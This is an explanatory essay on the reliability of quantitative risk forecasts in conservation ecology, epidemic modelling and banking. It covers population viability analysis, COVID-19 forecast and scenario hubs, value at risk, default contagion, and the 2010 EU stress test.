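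Conservation agencies often need to know the chance that a population will die out, and population viability analysis tries to estimate it. An analyst uses records of one population's births, deaths or yearly counts to estimate its average growth and how much that growth varies from year to year. A computer then simulates hundreds or thousands of possible futures. The estimated risk of extinction is the share of these futures in which the population dies out, and the estimated risk of "quasi-extinction" is the share in which it falls below some chosen size.

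Most such models reduce the rest of the community to random variation in one species' growth. In effect, the analyst has chosen a level at which to describe the system, as Allen and Starr recommended, and assumes that the predators, parasites and weather will keep varying as they did during the record. Good records are still scarce, but the models have become easy to build. *AI-enabled, user-modifiable, systems simulation web apps* (2026) describes having an AI system build a simple one from a written prompt.

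By the late 1990s, courts had rejected conclusions drawn from population viability analyses because of doubts about their reliability. Brook, O'Grady and colleagues (2000) responded with the first large test, in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology*. They found 21 populations with long enough records: 8 of birds, 11 of mammals, 1 of reptiles and 1 of fish. They used five software packages to fit models to the first half of each record, then compared the forecasts with the second half.

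Only one of the populations had gone extinct, so Brook and colleagues instead tested predictions of quasi-extinction, a fall below a threshold size. For each population, they found the threshold that the model gave it a 50% chance of falling below. If the forecasts were right, about half of the 21 populations should have fallen below their thresholds. Between 8 and 11 did, depending on the package. At the 90% thresholds, about 19 should have fallen, and between 16 and 19 did. Brook and colleagues found no significant bias and concluded that the method was accurate enough for classifying and managing endangered species.

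The test supports the claim that the forecasts were right on average. But at the 10% threshold, where about two populations should have fallen, the packages' results ranged from one to four. None differed significantly from two, so a package that halved or doubled the true risk could have passed.

The predicted total can also be right when the individual estimates are badly wrong. Suppose the models give every population a 50% risk of decline, when half of them really face 90% and the other half 10%. About half would still decline, as forecast, so the models would pass the test. In 2002, Stephen Ellner and other critics showed that this could easily happen. They simulated populations whose true risks they knew and used 12 years of data to forecast the next 12. The totals matched well, but the estimates for individual populations were scattered widely. A more realistic model with age groups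 did worse.

In *The use and abuse of population viability analysis*, Coulson, Mace and colleagues (2001) argued that the 21 populations were a biased sample. They also argued that such forecasts are accurate only when the data are extensive and reliable, and when birth and death rates keep the same distribution in future or change predictably. Most endangered species have much poorer data. Brook and colleagues had already warned that their result might not hold if birth and death rates changed substantially.

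### How far ahead can the forecasts reach?

Even with perfect counts and unchanging conditions, a short record limits the forecast. Fieberg and Ellner calculated the minimum uncertainty in 2000, and Ellner and Holmes (2008) restate it in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*. Suppose the only unknown is the average growth rate, which the analyst estimates from n yearly changes. If the estimated risk over the next T years is P, the 95% confidence interval runs between

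Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − 1.96√(T/n)) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) + 1.96√(T/n))

where Φ is the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve.

With data on 20 yearly changes and an estimated risk of 50%, the interval for a forecast 20 years ahead runs from 2.5% to 97.5%, which is nearly useless. It narrows to 19% to 81% for four years ahead and 27% to 73% for two. Fieberg and Ellner concluded that a precise estimate needs five to ten times as many years of data as the forecast covers. Published analyses most commonly forecast 100 years ahead, so by that standard they would need at least 500 years of counts.

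This seemed to settle the matter until Holmes and colleagues reported in 2007 that many 20-year records of threatened vertebrates gave fairly narrow intervals for forecasts of 20 to 50 years. Ellner and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, wrote their commentary together to resolve it. They found that the formula was correct for these species too. The intervals were narrower because the vertebrates' growth varied less from year to year than growth in the earlier studies, and when a population is steady, few of the probabilities being forecast are near 50%.

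The table gives an example calculated from their equations for two populations, one steady and one erratic. Each has been shrinking by about 10% a year, and ecologists have 25 yearly counts of it. The entries are 95% intervals for the chance that the population falls below a given size within 20 years. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of yearly growth is 0.08 for the steady population (the median among the vertebrates) and 0.25 for the erratic one.

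| Falls below | Steady population | Erratic population |
|---|---|---|
| Half its present size | 98% to 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 13.5% of its present size | 5% to 97% | 7% to 98% |
| 1% of its present size | practically 0% | 0% to 34% |

The trend alone would reduce the population to 13.5% of its present size, so neither record can show whether it will end up above or below that threshold. For the steady population, the two other questions have firm answers. The ecologists can work out beforehand which questions they can answer with their data, which is more useful than a general judgment about whether extinction is predictable.

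### Comparing plans instead of predicting losses

A manager who can't get a reliable probability may still want to know which of two plans is better. McCarthy, Andelman and Possingham (2003) tested whether models can make this comparison reliably in *Reliability of Relative Predictions in Population Viability Analysis*. They simulated 160 species with known risks, fitted a model to a limited record of each, and used it to choose between raising the growth rate by 5% and expanding the habitat enough to support 50% more animals.

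With ten years of data, the estimated risk of extinction over a century was often very unreliable. For a quarter of the species, estimates from repeated samples of data covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The model still picked the better plan 67% to 74% of the time, depending on the measure of risk, compared with 50% for guessing. With 100 years of data, it picked the better plan 92% to 93% of the time.

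These are best-case figures, because McCarthy and colleagues generated the data with the same type of model they used for the predictions. A real population may not behave as that type of model assumes. It is also unclear how reassuring it is to be right two times in three, though a manager who has to choose anyway should prefer that to choosing at random.

A later case shows that forecasts can also be badly wrong outside a simulation. In *How Accurate Are Population Predictions?*, Ferrer, García-Macía and colleagues (2025) checked a forecast for Egyptian vultures in an area with wind farms. It had predicted that the population would be extinct by dates that have now passed, but the population survived. One miss is weak evidence against a probabilistic method, and a warning can prompt people to prevent what it predicts. Still, managers were using a forecast that was far too pessimistic.

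Carroll, Lacy and colleagues (2019) compared two recovery plans for the Mexican wolf in *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis*. The plans used similar data and methods but recommended different recovery goals. Uncertainty about the biology accounted for only about half of the difference. The rest involved policy choices that more wolf data would not have settled, such as how much risk is acceptable.

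### When the estimates held up

The best results came from forecasts over about a decade, for well-studied populations whose conditions stayed much the same. Brook and colleagues' forecasts covered about 13 years on average. Ellner and Holmes warn that forecasts over 25 to 100 years that include only ordinary environmental variation are generally unreliable, even for steady populations. Such forecasts omit inbreeding, new predators, habitat loss and rare catastrophes, and a 25-year record may contain no catastrophes.

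Totals for a large group of species are also easier to estimate than the fate of one species, provided the individual estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent. An agency could then forecast how many of 200 species will decline, much as the life insurer forecasts deaths. Brook and colleagues also assumed independence, because their cases overlapped little in place or period. Independence would be a poor assumption for 200 species on the same warming coast.

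A long record matters less when one known cause outweighs everything the model leaves out. *Population viability analyses in COSEWIC status reports* (COSEWIC 2010), guidance from the committee that assesses endangered wildlife in Canada, allows numerical estimates of extinction risk where an analyst can make a robust calculation. It gives the example of a species that lives only in one forest, which loggers are expected to clear within twenty years.

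## What did epidemiology learn about simulating outbreaks?

Suppose an infected traveller arrives in a city where nobody is immune, carrying a disease that each case passes to three other people on average. If the disease spreads as unevenly as SARS did in 2003, the outbreak will probably die out by itself, whereas if every case infected exactly three people, one case would become three, then nine, then twenty-seven.

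The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that one case infects. In 2005, James Lloyd-Smith and three colleagues introduced a second number, the dispersion parameter k, which describes how unevenly cases spread the disease. When k is low, most cases infect nobody and a few "superspreaders" infect many. When k is very high, the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if all cases were equally infectious and any differences were due to chance.

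*Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives a dispersion parameter, k, of 0.16 for SARS. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* gives a k of about 0.1 for COVID-19, which would mean that roughly 10% of cases caused 80% of onward infections.

Let s be the chance that the chain of infections from one case eventually dies out. If that case infects n people, all n of their chains must die out too, which has probability sⁿ if the chains are independent. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues described n with a negative binomial distribution, which has mean R and dispersion k. Averaging sⁿ over that distribution gives

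s = (1 + R(1 − s)/k)^(−k)

The equation always has the solution s = 1, but when R is above 1, the probability that an introduction dies out is the smaller solution. With R = 3 and k = 0.16, s is 0.76, so about 76% of introductions die out. With Poisson-distributed transmission and the same R, the equation becomes s = e^(−R(1−s)), and only about 6% die out.

The difference arises because 62% of cases in the uneven disease infect nobody, compared with 5% in the Poisson one. Both diseases produce the same expected number of cases, so the uneven disease's outbreaks, fewer of which survive, must be larger when they do. After the same number of generations, its surviving outbreaks are on average about four times as large as those of the Poisson disease.

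City officials can therefore easily underestimate a dangerous disease if they judge it by their city's history. Three introductions in a row would die out 44% of the time, but after ten independent introductions, the chance of at least one lasting outbreak is more than 90%.

Knowing k doesn't let anyone predict who the superspreaders will be. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz note that the people who infected unusually many others with SARS shared no obvious attributes that would have identified them beforehand.

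### Averages or individuals

A compartmental model divides the population into groups, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and tracks only the size of each group. If S and I are the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, the simplest version is

dS/dt = −βSI and dI/dt = βSI − γI

where β is the rate at which an infectious person passes on the disease and γ is the rate of recovery. The reproduction number at the start, R₀, is β/γ. Everyone in a compartment behaves like its average member. This is a reasonable simplification once there are thousands of cases, because differences in how many people each case infects largely average out, as deaths do for a life insurer.

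An individual-based model, an agent-based model of people, instead gives each simulated person an age, a household and perhaps a school or workplace, then uses chance to determine who infects whom. Modellers need this detail when the answer depends on who meets whom, such as how much household quarantine would help if families spend more time together. Whether a few cases will die out also depends on variation between individuals, but modellers can work that out with the equation for s, without simulating a country.

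More detailed models have more parameters to estimate. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that complex models add little for setting policy. In one comparison, the results from three versions of a more complex model differed more from one another than their average differed from a simpler model's results.

That argument is strongest for totals. With an R₀ of 2.4, the two equations above imply that an unchecked epidemic eventually infects 88% of the population. A very detailed simulation by Imperial College London gave 81%. But a modeller can't use the equations to predict the effect of closing schools without already knowing how much it would reduce β.

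### Half a million deaths, if nobody reacts

The Imperial simulation became the best-known epidemic model of the pandemic. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues adapted it from an individual-based model of influenza for *Report 9*, published on 16 March 2020. They used census and commuting data to place simulated people in households, schools and workplaces. In the model, about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community.

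The model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and nobody changed their behaviour. These figures left out any extra deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals.

A hand calculation reproduces most of the British figure of 510,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die. Multiplying a population of about 65 million by the 81% infected, and then by this fatality rate, gives roughly 470,000 deaths. The total therefore depends heavily on the fatality rate and only a little on the simulated schools and offices. The rate's 95% interval ran from 0.4% to 1.4%, and scaling the 510,000 to match would give a range of about 230,000 to 790,000.

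The report's figure of 510,000 deaths was a conditional projection of what would happen if nobody responded to the epidemic, rather than a forecast. Ferguson and colleagues themselves called the absence of any response "unlikely", and Britain went into lockdown a week after the report came out. Nobody observed the epidemic they had modelled, so a death toll far below 510,000 doesn't show whether the projection was right or too high.

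The two are related by a simple formula:

P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | response) × P(response)

To forecast an outbreak, a model has to add up the outcomes of all the ways people might respond, weighting each by its probability. *Report 9* estimated outcomes for several responses but didn't estimate how likely each response was, so it could not produce a forecast. A simulation of AI agents has the same limitation when it assumes how their operators will react.

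Ferguson and colleagues mainly wanted to compare policies. The table shows the deaths they projected in Great Britain over two years under the most and least favourable settings they reported for the suppression policies. Distancing and school closures start when weekly intensive-care cases exceed a trigger, and stop when those cases fall to a quarter of the trigger.

| Policy | R₀ of 2.0, trigger of 60 cases | R₀ of 2.6, trigger of 400 cases |
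|---|---|---|
| No response | 410,000 | 550,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing | 47,000 | 120,000 |
| Case isolation, distancing and school closure | 6,400 | 71,000 |
| All four measures | 5,600 | 48,000 |

Deaths under the strictest policy differ by a factor of almost nine between the columns, but the policies rank in the same order. The ranking is much more robust than the death tolls, at least to changes in R₀ and the trigger. It could still be wrong if the model's other assumptions are wrong. For example, the projected benefit of closing schools assumes that children transmit the virus as much as adults.

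### Nine hundred and forty parameters

CovidSim, the program behind *Report 9*, takes 940 input parameters. Computational scientists later tested how much uncertainty about these inputs affects the results. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 parameters and found the 19 that mattered most. They gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

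Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in projected deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before cases isolated, and how far social distancing reduced contacts. The last two depend on people and policy more than on the virus.

The relative spread of the output was about three times the average spread of the inputs in the stricter scenario, and twice in the looser one. *Report 9* had estimated 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The mean across the new runs was almost double that, and some unlikely outcomes were five or six times as high.

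Even these wider ranges did not fit the recorded deaths well. The stricter scenario clearly produced too few deaths, and the looser one fit better, but still poorly. This was partly because neither scenario matched what Britain did, and the simulated epidemics also took off too slowly. Varying a model's parameters can't reveal a process missing from the model or a scenario that doesn't match events.

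Reproducibility is not enough either, because a model can produce the same wrong result every time. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files that reproduce the original tables, which helps catch programming errors but doesn't show that the tables are accurate.

### Forecasts that people could score

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a University of Massachusetts laboratory started the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Teams submitted probabilistic forecasts every week, and the hub combined them into an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks.

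They used the weighted interval score, which rewards forecasts for narrow ranges and penalizes them when the outcome falls outside the range. Lower scores are better. For a single 95% interval, the unweighted score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the outcome. A forecast of 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 if the outcome is inside the range, but 500 if there are 210 deaths. The full score is a weighted average over several intervals.

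For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the ensemble had 39% less error than a naive baseline forecast that deaths would stay at last week's level. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. The best single model had 37% less error than the baseline, but people using the ensemble did not have to know in advance which model would be best. The ensemble was also the only model to rank in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts.

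The ensemble was also better calibrated than most of its members. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, while the intervals from three models contained it less than 35% of the time.

As one would expect from the variance formula for AI agents, averaging the models' forecasts did not remove the errors they shared. Models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some waves, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

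Accuracy also declined quickly the further ahead teams forecast. Across all teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. Much of the increase came from forecasts that failed to allow for new surges.

Forecasts of cases did worse than forecasts of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts and again found that ensembles did best. But during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% intervals. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, in contrast, reports that ensembles were not superior, and that about two-thirds of models failed to beat the assumption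 that case numbers would stay the same.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the evaluations measured different things. The harsher one measured the percentage error of case forecasts, while Cramer and colleagues scored full predicted distributions of deaths. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so forecasters can partly predict them from cases already reported, but they have much less warning of a new wave of cases.

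### Scoring an "if"

In December 2020, modellers set up a second hub, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, for questions about the months ahead. It asked several teams to model the same scenarios, usually four at a time. The four scenarios combined high and low values of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads.

In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) scored these conditional projections in a way that separated errors in the scenarios' assumptions from errors in the models. They first compared the scenarios with what happened, then scored the models only on the weeks and scenarios that had stayed closest to reality, which made up 31% of the total.

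The scenarios covered the factors they included fairly well. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of these factors, and for 14 of them the true value fell between the high and low assumptions. Factors that nobody had included were a larger problem. Unanticipated variants invalidated the assumptions of seven of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Omicron made one further round obsolete before its release.

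When the scenarios' assumptions held, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. Part of this improvement came from how the hub combined the models. If one model projects 90 to 110 deaths and another projects 990 to 1,010, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 540 to 560, a range that overlaps neither projection. The hub instead averaged the probabilities, which keeps both possibilities, and dropped the most extreme values.

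The ensemble had 39% to 58% less error than a forecast of no change, depending on whether the target was cases, hospital admissions or deaths. It was less accurate than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, but those used more recent data for most of the period. It predicted only 24% of the increases, which are what hospitals most need to know about.

Projections could be wrong even when their scenarios' assumptions were right. In two rounds, the scenarios covered how easily the Delta variant actually spread, but the projections still missed the timing and size of its wave, partly because vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast. The scenarios closest to reality gave the best projections in only 57% of comparisons, so some projections were accurate despite wrong assumptions. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the plausible scenarios afterwards may give the projections an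 advantage in comparisons with ordinary forecasts.

Officials used the hub mainly to compare options, and two rounds informed the 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. For such a decision, an accurate death toll matters less than an accurate estimate of the difference between the scenarios with and without boosters. That difference is harder to check than the death toll, because only one of the two scenarios can happen.

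### Did forecasting fail?

In June 2020, before most of these records existed, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that epidemic modellers had failed many times. One model had predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia reopening, but 896 people died. For swine flu, modellers had predicted 3,100 to 65,000 deaths in the UK, but 457 people died. Ioannidis and colleagues blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other causes. They also argued that exaggerated forecasts did harm, for example by frightening people with heart attacks away from hospitals.

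Their strongest evidence concerns short-term forecasts. They reported that some models failed to predict even the next day's deaths, when there was no time for a policy or a new variant to change the outcome. Their longer-term examples are more mixed. One forecast for deaths from mad cow disease ranged from 50 to 150,000. The outcome fell within that range, close to the bottom, but the range was too wide to be very useful.

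One reply is that some of the alarming figures were conditional projections, and the responses they prompted stopped the conditions from holding. Ioannidis and colleagues anticipated this reply and called it a "slippery, defensive path". Their objection has merit, because a projection can't be refuted if every miss can be blamed on its conditions. The best answer is to write down the conditions in advance and check them separately, as Howerton and colleagues later did.

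Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, thought both the forecasters and their critics were wrong because they treated a single number as the proper basis for decisions, a view quoted in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). He argued that deaths in epidemics are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the total. An average or a most likely value is then a poor measure of the danger. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected to using single-valued forecasts at all.

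Ioannidis and colleagues answered that serious modellers already use whole distributions, and that Taleb's evidence came from 72 famous epidemics and left out countless small ones. The omission is a good reason not to use these epidemics to estimate how often an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, but it matters less for what they show about the size of catastrophes, because the missing outbreaks were mostly small.

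The two sides also disagreed about how burdensome precautions are. Taleb compared early action to wearing a seat belt. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that a seat belt is almost no burden, whereas a long lockdown is more like banning all travel. They accepted immediate lockdown while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, but wanted governments to reconsider as data arrived. Better forecasts alone could not settle the disagreement, because it also depends on how much harm the precautions do.

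Later records only partly support the claim that "forecasting has failed". Many individual models were overconfident or no better than assuming no change, and case forecasts failed most often at the start of a wave. But the ensemble's forecasts of deaths a few weeks ahead were clearly better than assuming no change.

### Practising on influenza

Modellers have continued this scoring with seasonal influenza in the CDC's FluSight challenge, where they forecast hospital admissions in real time, but only one to three weeks ahead. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, published in October 2026, reports that 38 models had enough forecasts to be evaluated for the 2024–25 season.

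One open question is whether an ensemble should give more weight to models that have recently done well. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza (2026)* tests this on three influenza seasons. It also reports that such weighting worked well for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, where the models' skill was stable, but less well for cases, where skill changed from week to week. Past performance is therefore a poor basis for weighting models when changing conditions keep altering which one is best.

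Repeated scoring can help a team improve its own model. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, from September 2026, describes a system that ranked 9th of 17 in its first FluSight season. Its 50% intervals contained only 36% of outcomes. Two seasons later, after its developers had revised the method and its training data, it was among the top models. This is one team's account of its own system, but it shows how forecasters benefit when a disease returns every winter and they can check their forecasts against new results every week. They can't practice this way on a new virus before its first wave.

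## What did finance learn about estimating systemic risk?

Banks can check their forecasts every trading day, even more often than influenza forecasters can. By 2007, the largest banks had years of daily forecasts of how much they might lose, but those forecasts failed in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The crisis was a case of systemic risk, the risk that a whole system stops working normally because of how its parts are connected or correlated. The banks had mostly forecast their losses as if each bank were alone.

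### A threshold drawn from calm years

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day 1% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than that on two or three trading days a year. The most common way to estimate VaR is historical simulation. The bank calculates how much its current holdings would have gained or lost on each of, say, the past 500 trading days, and sorts the results. The fifth-worst result is roughly the 1% VaR. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, VaR is a single point on the risk curve, so it doesn't show whether losses beyond the threshold would be slightly larger or ruinous.

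Historical simulation assumes that tomorrow will resemble some day in the record. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, showed how unusual the record from the decade before the crisis was by comparing it with data going back in some cases to the seventeenth century. Over the long run, UK economic growth had varied four times as much as it did in that decade, and unemployment five times as much. When he added crisis data to the share returns of several UK banks, their VaR rose by almost 60% on average.

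In August 2007, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs reported price moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. Under a normal curve, a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should occur about once in the age of the universe, so Haldane concluded that the model was wrong.

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compared five large US banks' own daily 1% VaRs with their trading gains and losses. A 1% VaR should be exceeded on two or three trading days a year. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded VaR. During the crisis, they exceeded it on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, 5% at the fourth and 10%, or about 25 days a year, at the fifth.

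Over the whole period, though, the rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%, so they would have passed a check of the total alone. As with the population forecasts in ecology, the total hid large errors. In this case, there was too much caution in the calm years and too little in the crisis.

One reason was that the banks drew on about three years of market data on average, so a few turbulent weeks barely changed the estimate. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a method that gives more weight to recent swings in a bank's profits. Losses in the crisis still exceeded this method's VaR too often, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own VaR, and those losses no longer came in clusters. Their follow-up, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), found that the banks' own figures were too cautious again after the crisis.

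### When everyone sells by the same rule

A longer record would have helped, but it would not have solved a problem that Danielsson and Shin described in *Endogenous Risk* (2002), five years before the crisis. Endogenous risk comes from shocks that a system generates or amplifies itself, as opposed to shocks from outside.

Their illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which wobbled so much when it opened in June 2000 that it was closed for more than 18 months. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step. If thousands of people walk independently, those pushes should cancel, like the errors of unrelated agents. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which moved it further. In later tests, the wobble grew only slightly as the number of walkers rose to 156, then sharply when ten more joined, so a trial with 150 people would have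 given little warning.

Danielsson and Shin argue that the same thing happens in a market when traders react to prices and their trades also move prices. Suppose every 1% fall forces some traders to sell, and their sales push the price down by a further k%. An outside shock of 1% then produces a total fall of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) per cent

The price falls by 2% when k is 0.5 and by 10% when k is 0.9. When k reaches 1, the price keeps falling. The value of k depends on how many traders follow the same rule and how much they have borrowed. Prices recorded when k was small can't show what will happen after k has grown.

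The US stock market crash of October 1987 is their clearest example. Funds holding about $100 billion followed "portfolio insurance", a rule of selling as prices fall. In the three trading days to Friday 16 October, the market fell by around 10%. Under the rule, the funds should have sold about $12 billion, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so the market opened on Monday with a large backlog of sales.

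It is less clear that VaR itself set off such a spiral in 2007–2008. If falling markets raise every bank's VaR at once, the banks may all have to sell to stay within their limits. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaRs rose together, but over months, and they doubted that such a slow adjustment could produce the strong feedback theorists had predicted. The slow models forecast poorly but may have reduced forced selling, because if every bank had used a faster, more accurate model, they might all have sold on the same day.

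Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, model this circularity mathematically. Traders act on the risk they perceive, and their actions produce the actual risk. The model's solution is a level of risk at which the two agree.

### What a bank owes and what it has

Banks also affect one another through loans. If one can't repay, its lenders may be unable to repay theirs. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to calculate where such a chain ends. Each bank pays the lesser of what it owes and what it has:

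pᵢ = min(p̄ᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢpⱼ)

Here p̄ᵢ is the total that bank i owes, eᵢ is the value of its outside assets, such as mortgages, and aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts owed to bank i. What a bank can pay depends on what others pay it, so the payments have to be solved for together. One way is to assume that every bank pays in full, recalculate what each can pay, and repeat until the payments stop changing. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

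In a hypothetical system of three banks, A owes B 10 and B owes C 10. A, B and C have outside assets worth 12, 2 and 5. A shock then cuts A's outside assets from 12 to 4.

| Bank | Outside assets after the shock | Receives | Owes | Pays | Fall in net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A and B both default, and C loses 4 although it never lent to A. But the three banks' net worth falls by 8 in total, the same amount the shock destroyed. The chain spread the loss without adding to it, and each bank's own capital absorbed some of it.

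Default chains explain less than one might expect, partly because the damage that one bank's failure can do through them is limited. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, derived a limit that can be calculated without knowing who lends to whom. It equals the bank's outside assets minus its net worth, multiplied by the share of its debts that it owes to other financial institutions. The bank's failure cannot topple a group of others whose combined net worth exceeds this limit. Across the 50 largest banks in European stress test data from 2011, the limit averaged 3.2 times the bank's net worth.

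Glasserman and Young then asked whether a group of banks is more likely to fail through a chain of failures or through separate losses. In one of their examples, a hub bank with a net worth of 10 owes 10 to each of four smaller banks, each with a net worth of 5. The hub would have to lose more than 80 to bring down all four. Separate losses of 10 at the hub and 5 at each smaller bank, 30 in total, would wipe out all five directly. If the shocks are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 10, the probability of the separate losses is about 1 in 20, and the probability of the chain is about 1 in 3,000.

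The comparison holds for several common shock distributions, and real shocks tend to hit many banks at once, which makes direct failures even more likely. But Glasserman and Young acknowledge that if losses are fat-tailed, one enormous shock can be more likely than several independent moderate ones. Taleb stressed this property of fat tails in the argument over epidemics.

Fire sales, in which a bank sells assets quickly to raise cash, can do more damage because they create new losses. Suppose A raises its 4 by selling the same kind of assets that B and C hold, and the sale cuts the price of those assets by 20%. B's assets fall from 2 to 1.6, so it can pay only 5.6, and C's fall from 5 to 4. The banks' combined loss rises from 8 to 9.4. Any other bank holding those assets loses too, even if it has never lent to anyone in the chain.

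If investors start to doubt that a bank will repay, its debts lose market value and their holders have to record a loss, even if the bank never defaults. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that about two-thirds of the losses from doubtful counterparties in the crisis came from such markdowns and a third from defaults.

Even a good estimate of how often financial contagion occurs can be falsely reassuring. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, found that contagion in their model could be very unlikely yet spread extremely widely when it occurred. They warned that a system's resilience to large past shocks is not a reliable guide to how it will withstand the next one.

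### Are banks like species?

Haldane and Robert May, whose stability criterion had surprised ecologists in the 1970s, applied this kind of model to finance in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011). They compared three ways a bank failure can spread. Losses on loans weaken at each step because a failed bank's creditors share them, but falls in asset prices grow as more banks fail. Hoarding, in which banks stop lending to one another, also spreads without weakening.

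Haldane and May also showed why banks that look safer individually can be more dangerous together. Suppose there are N banks and N unrelated types of asset, and each type of asset has a small chance ε of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability ε, and all fail together with probability εᴺ. If every bank instead holds an equal share of every asset, each is much less likely to fail, but their holdings are identical, so if one fails, they all do. In their toy model, this happens with probability (Nᴺ/N!)εᴺ, which is Nᴺ/N! times the probability that all fail when each holds a different asset.

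With five banks and ε at 1%, the chance that a given bank fails drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 380 million, but the chance that all five fail rises 26-fold. With ten banks, the chance that all ten fail rises more than 2,700-fold. The exact multiples depend on the toy model's assumptions about asset values. The direction of these changes matters more, because a supervisor who checked each bank separately would conclude that spreading their holdings had only reduced risk.

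In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected to drawing policy from such models. Banks can change what they are and whom they deal with almost instantly, whereas standard food-web models hold these things fixed. Small changes in assumptions can also make a stable model unstable. Johnson asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. In a reply printed alongside, the economist Thomas Lux said that the useful similarity between food webs and banking systems is in how their parts connect, and that bank regulation had ignored those connections by examining each bank on its own.

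Ecology offers some support for Johnson, since Allesina and Tang found that rearranging the same interactions could make a stable community unstable. Haldane and May called their models deliberately oversimplified and their policy lessons tentative. Those lessons are mostly rankings, such as that the largest and most connected banks should hold more capital than the rest. A crude model may support such rankings, as in ecology, but Johnson is right that someone has to test whether they hold under different assumptions.

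### Passing the wrong test

In a stress test, supervisors specify a severe shock and calculate whether each bank would survive it. They do not need to estimate the shock's probability, but they still have to choose the right shock.

European supervisors published the results of a stress test of 91 banks on 23 July 2010. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), the adverse scenario combined a second recession with a fall in the value of government bonds. Seven banks failed, and together needed €3.5 billion of extra capital. The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests* reported that Ireland's two largest banks passed, Bank of Ireland with €933 million to spare and Allied Irish Banks with €352 million, and that their shares rose on the news.

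Four months later, on 21 November, Ireland asked for international aid. By then both banks were waiting for bailouts, as the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) pointed out. The rescue came to €85 billion. Agence Europe's *Irish aid package approved* (2010) lists €10 billion of it to recapitalize Irish banks immediately, with another €25 billion in reserve. The €10 billion was almost three times the shortfall that the test had found across the whole EU.

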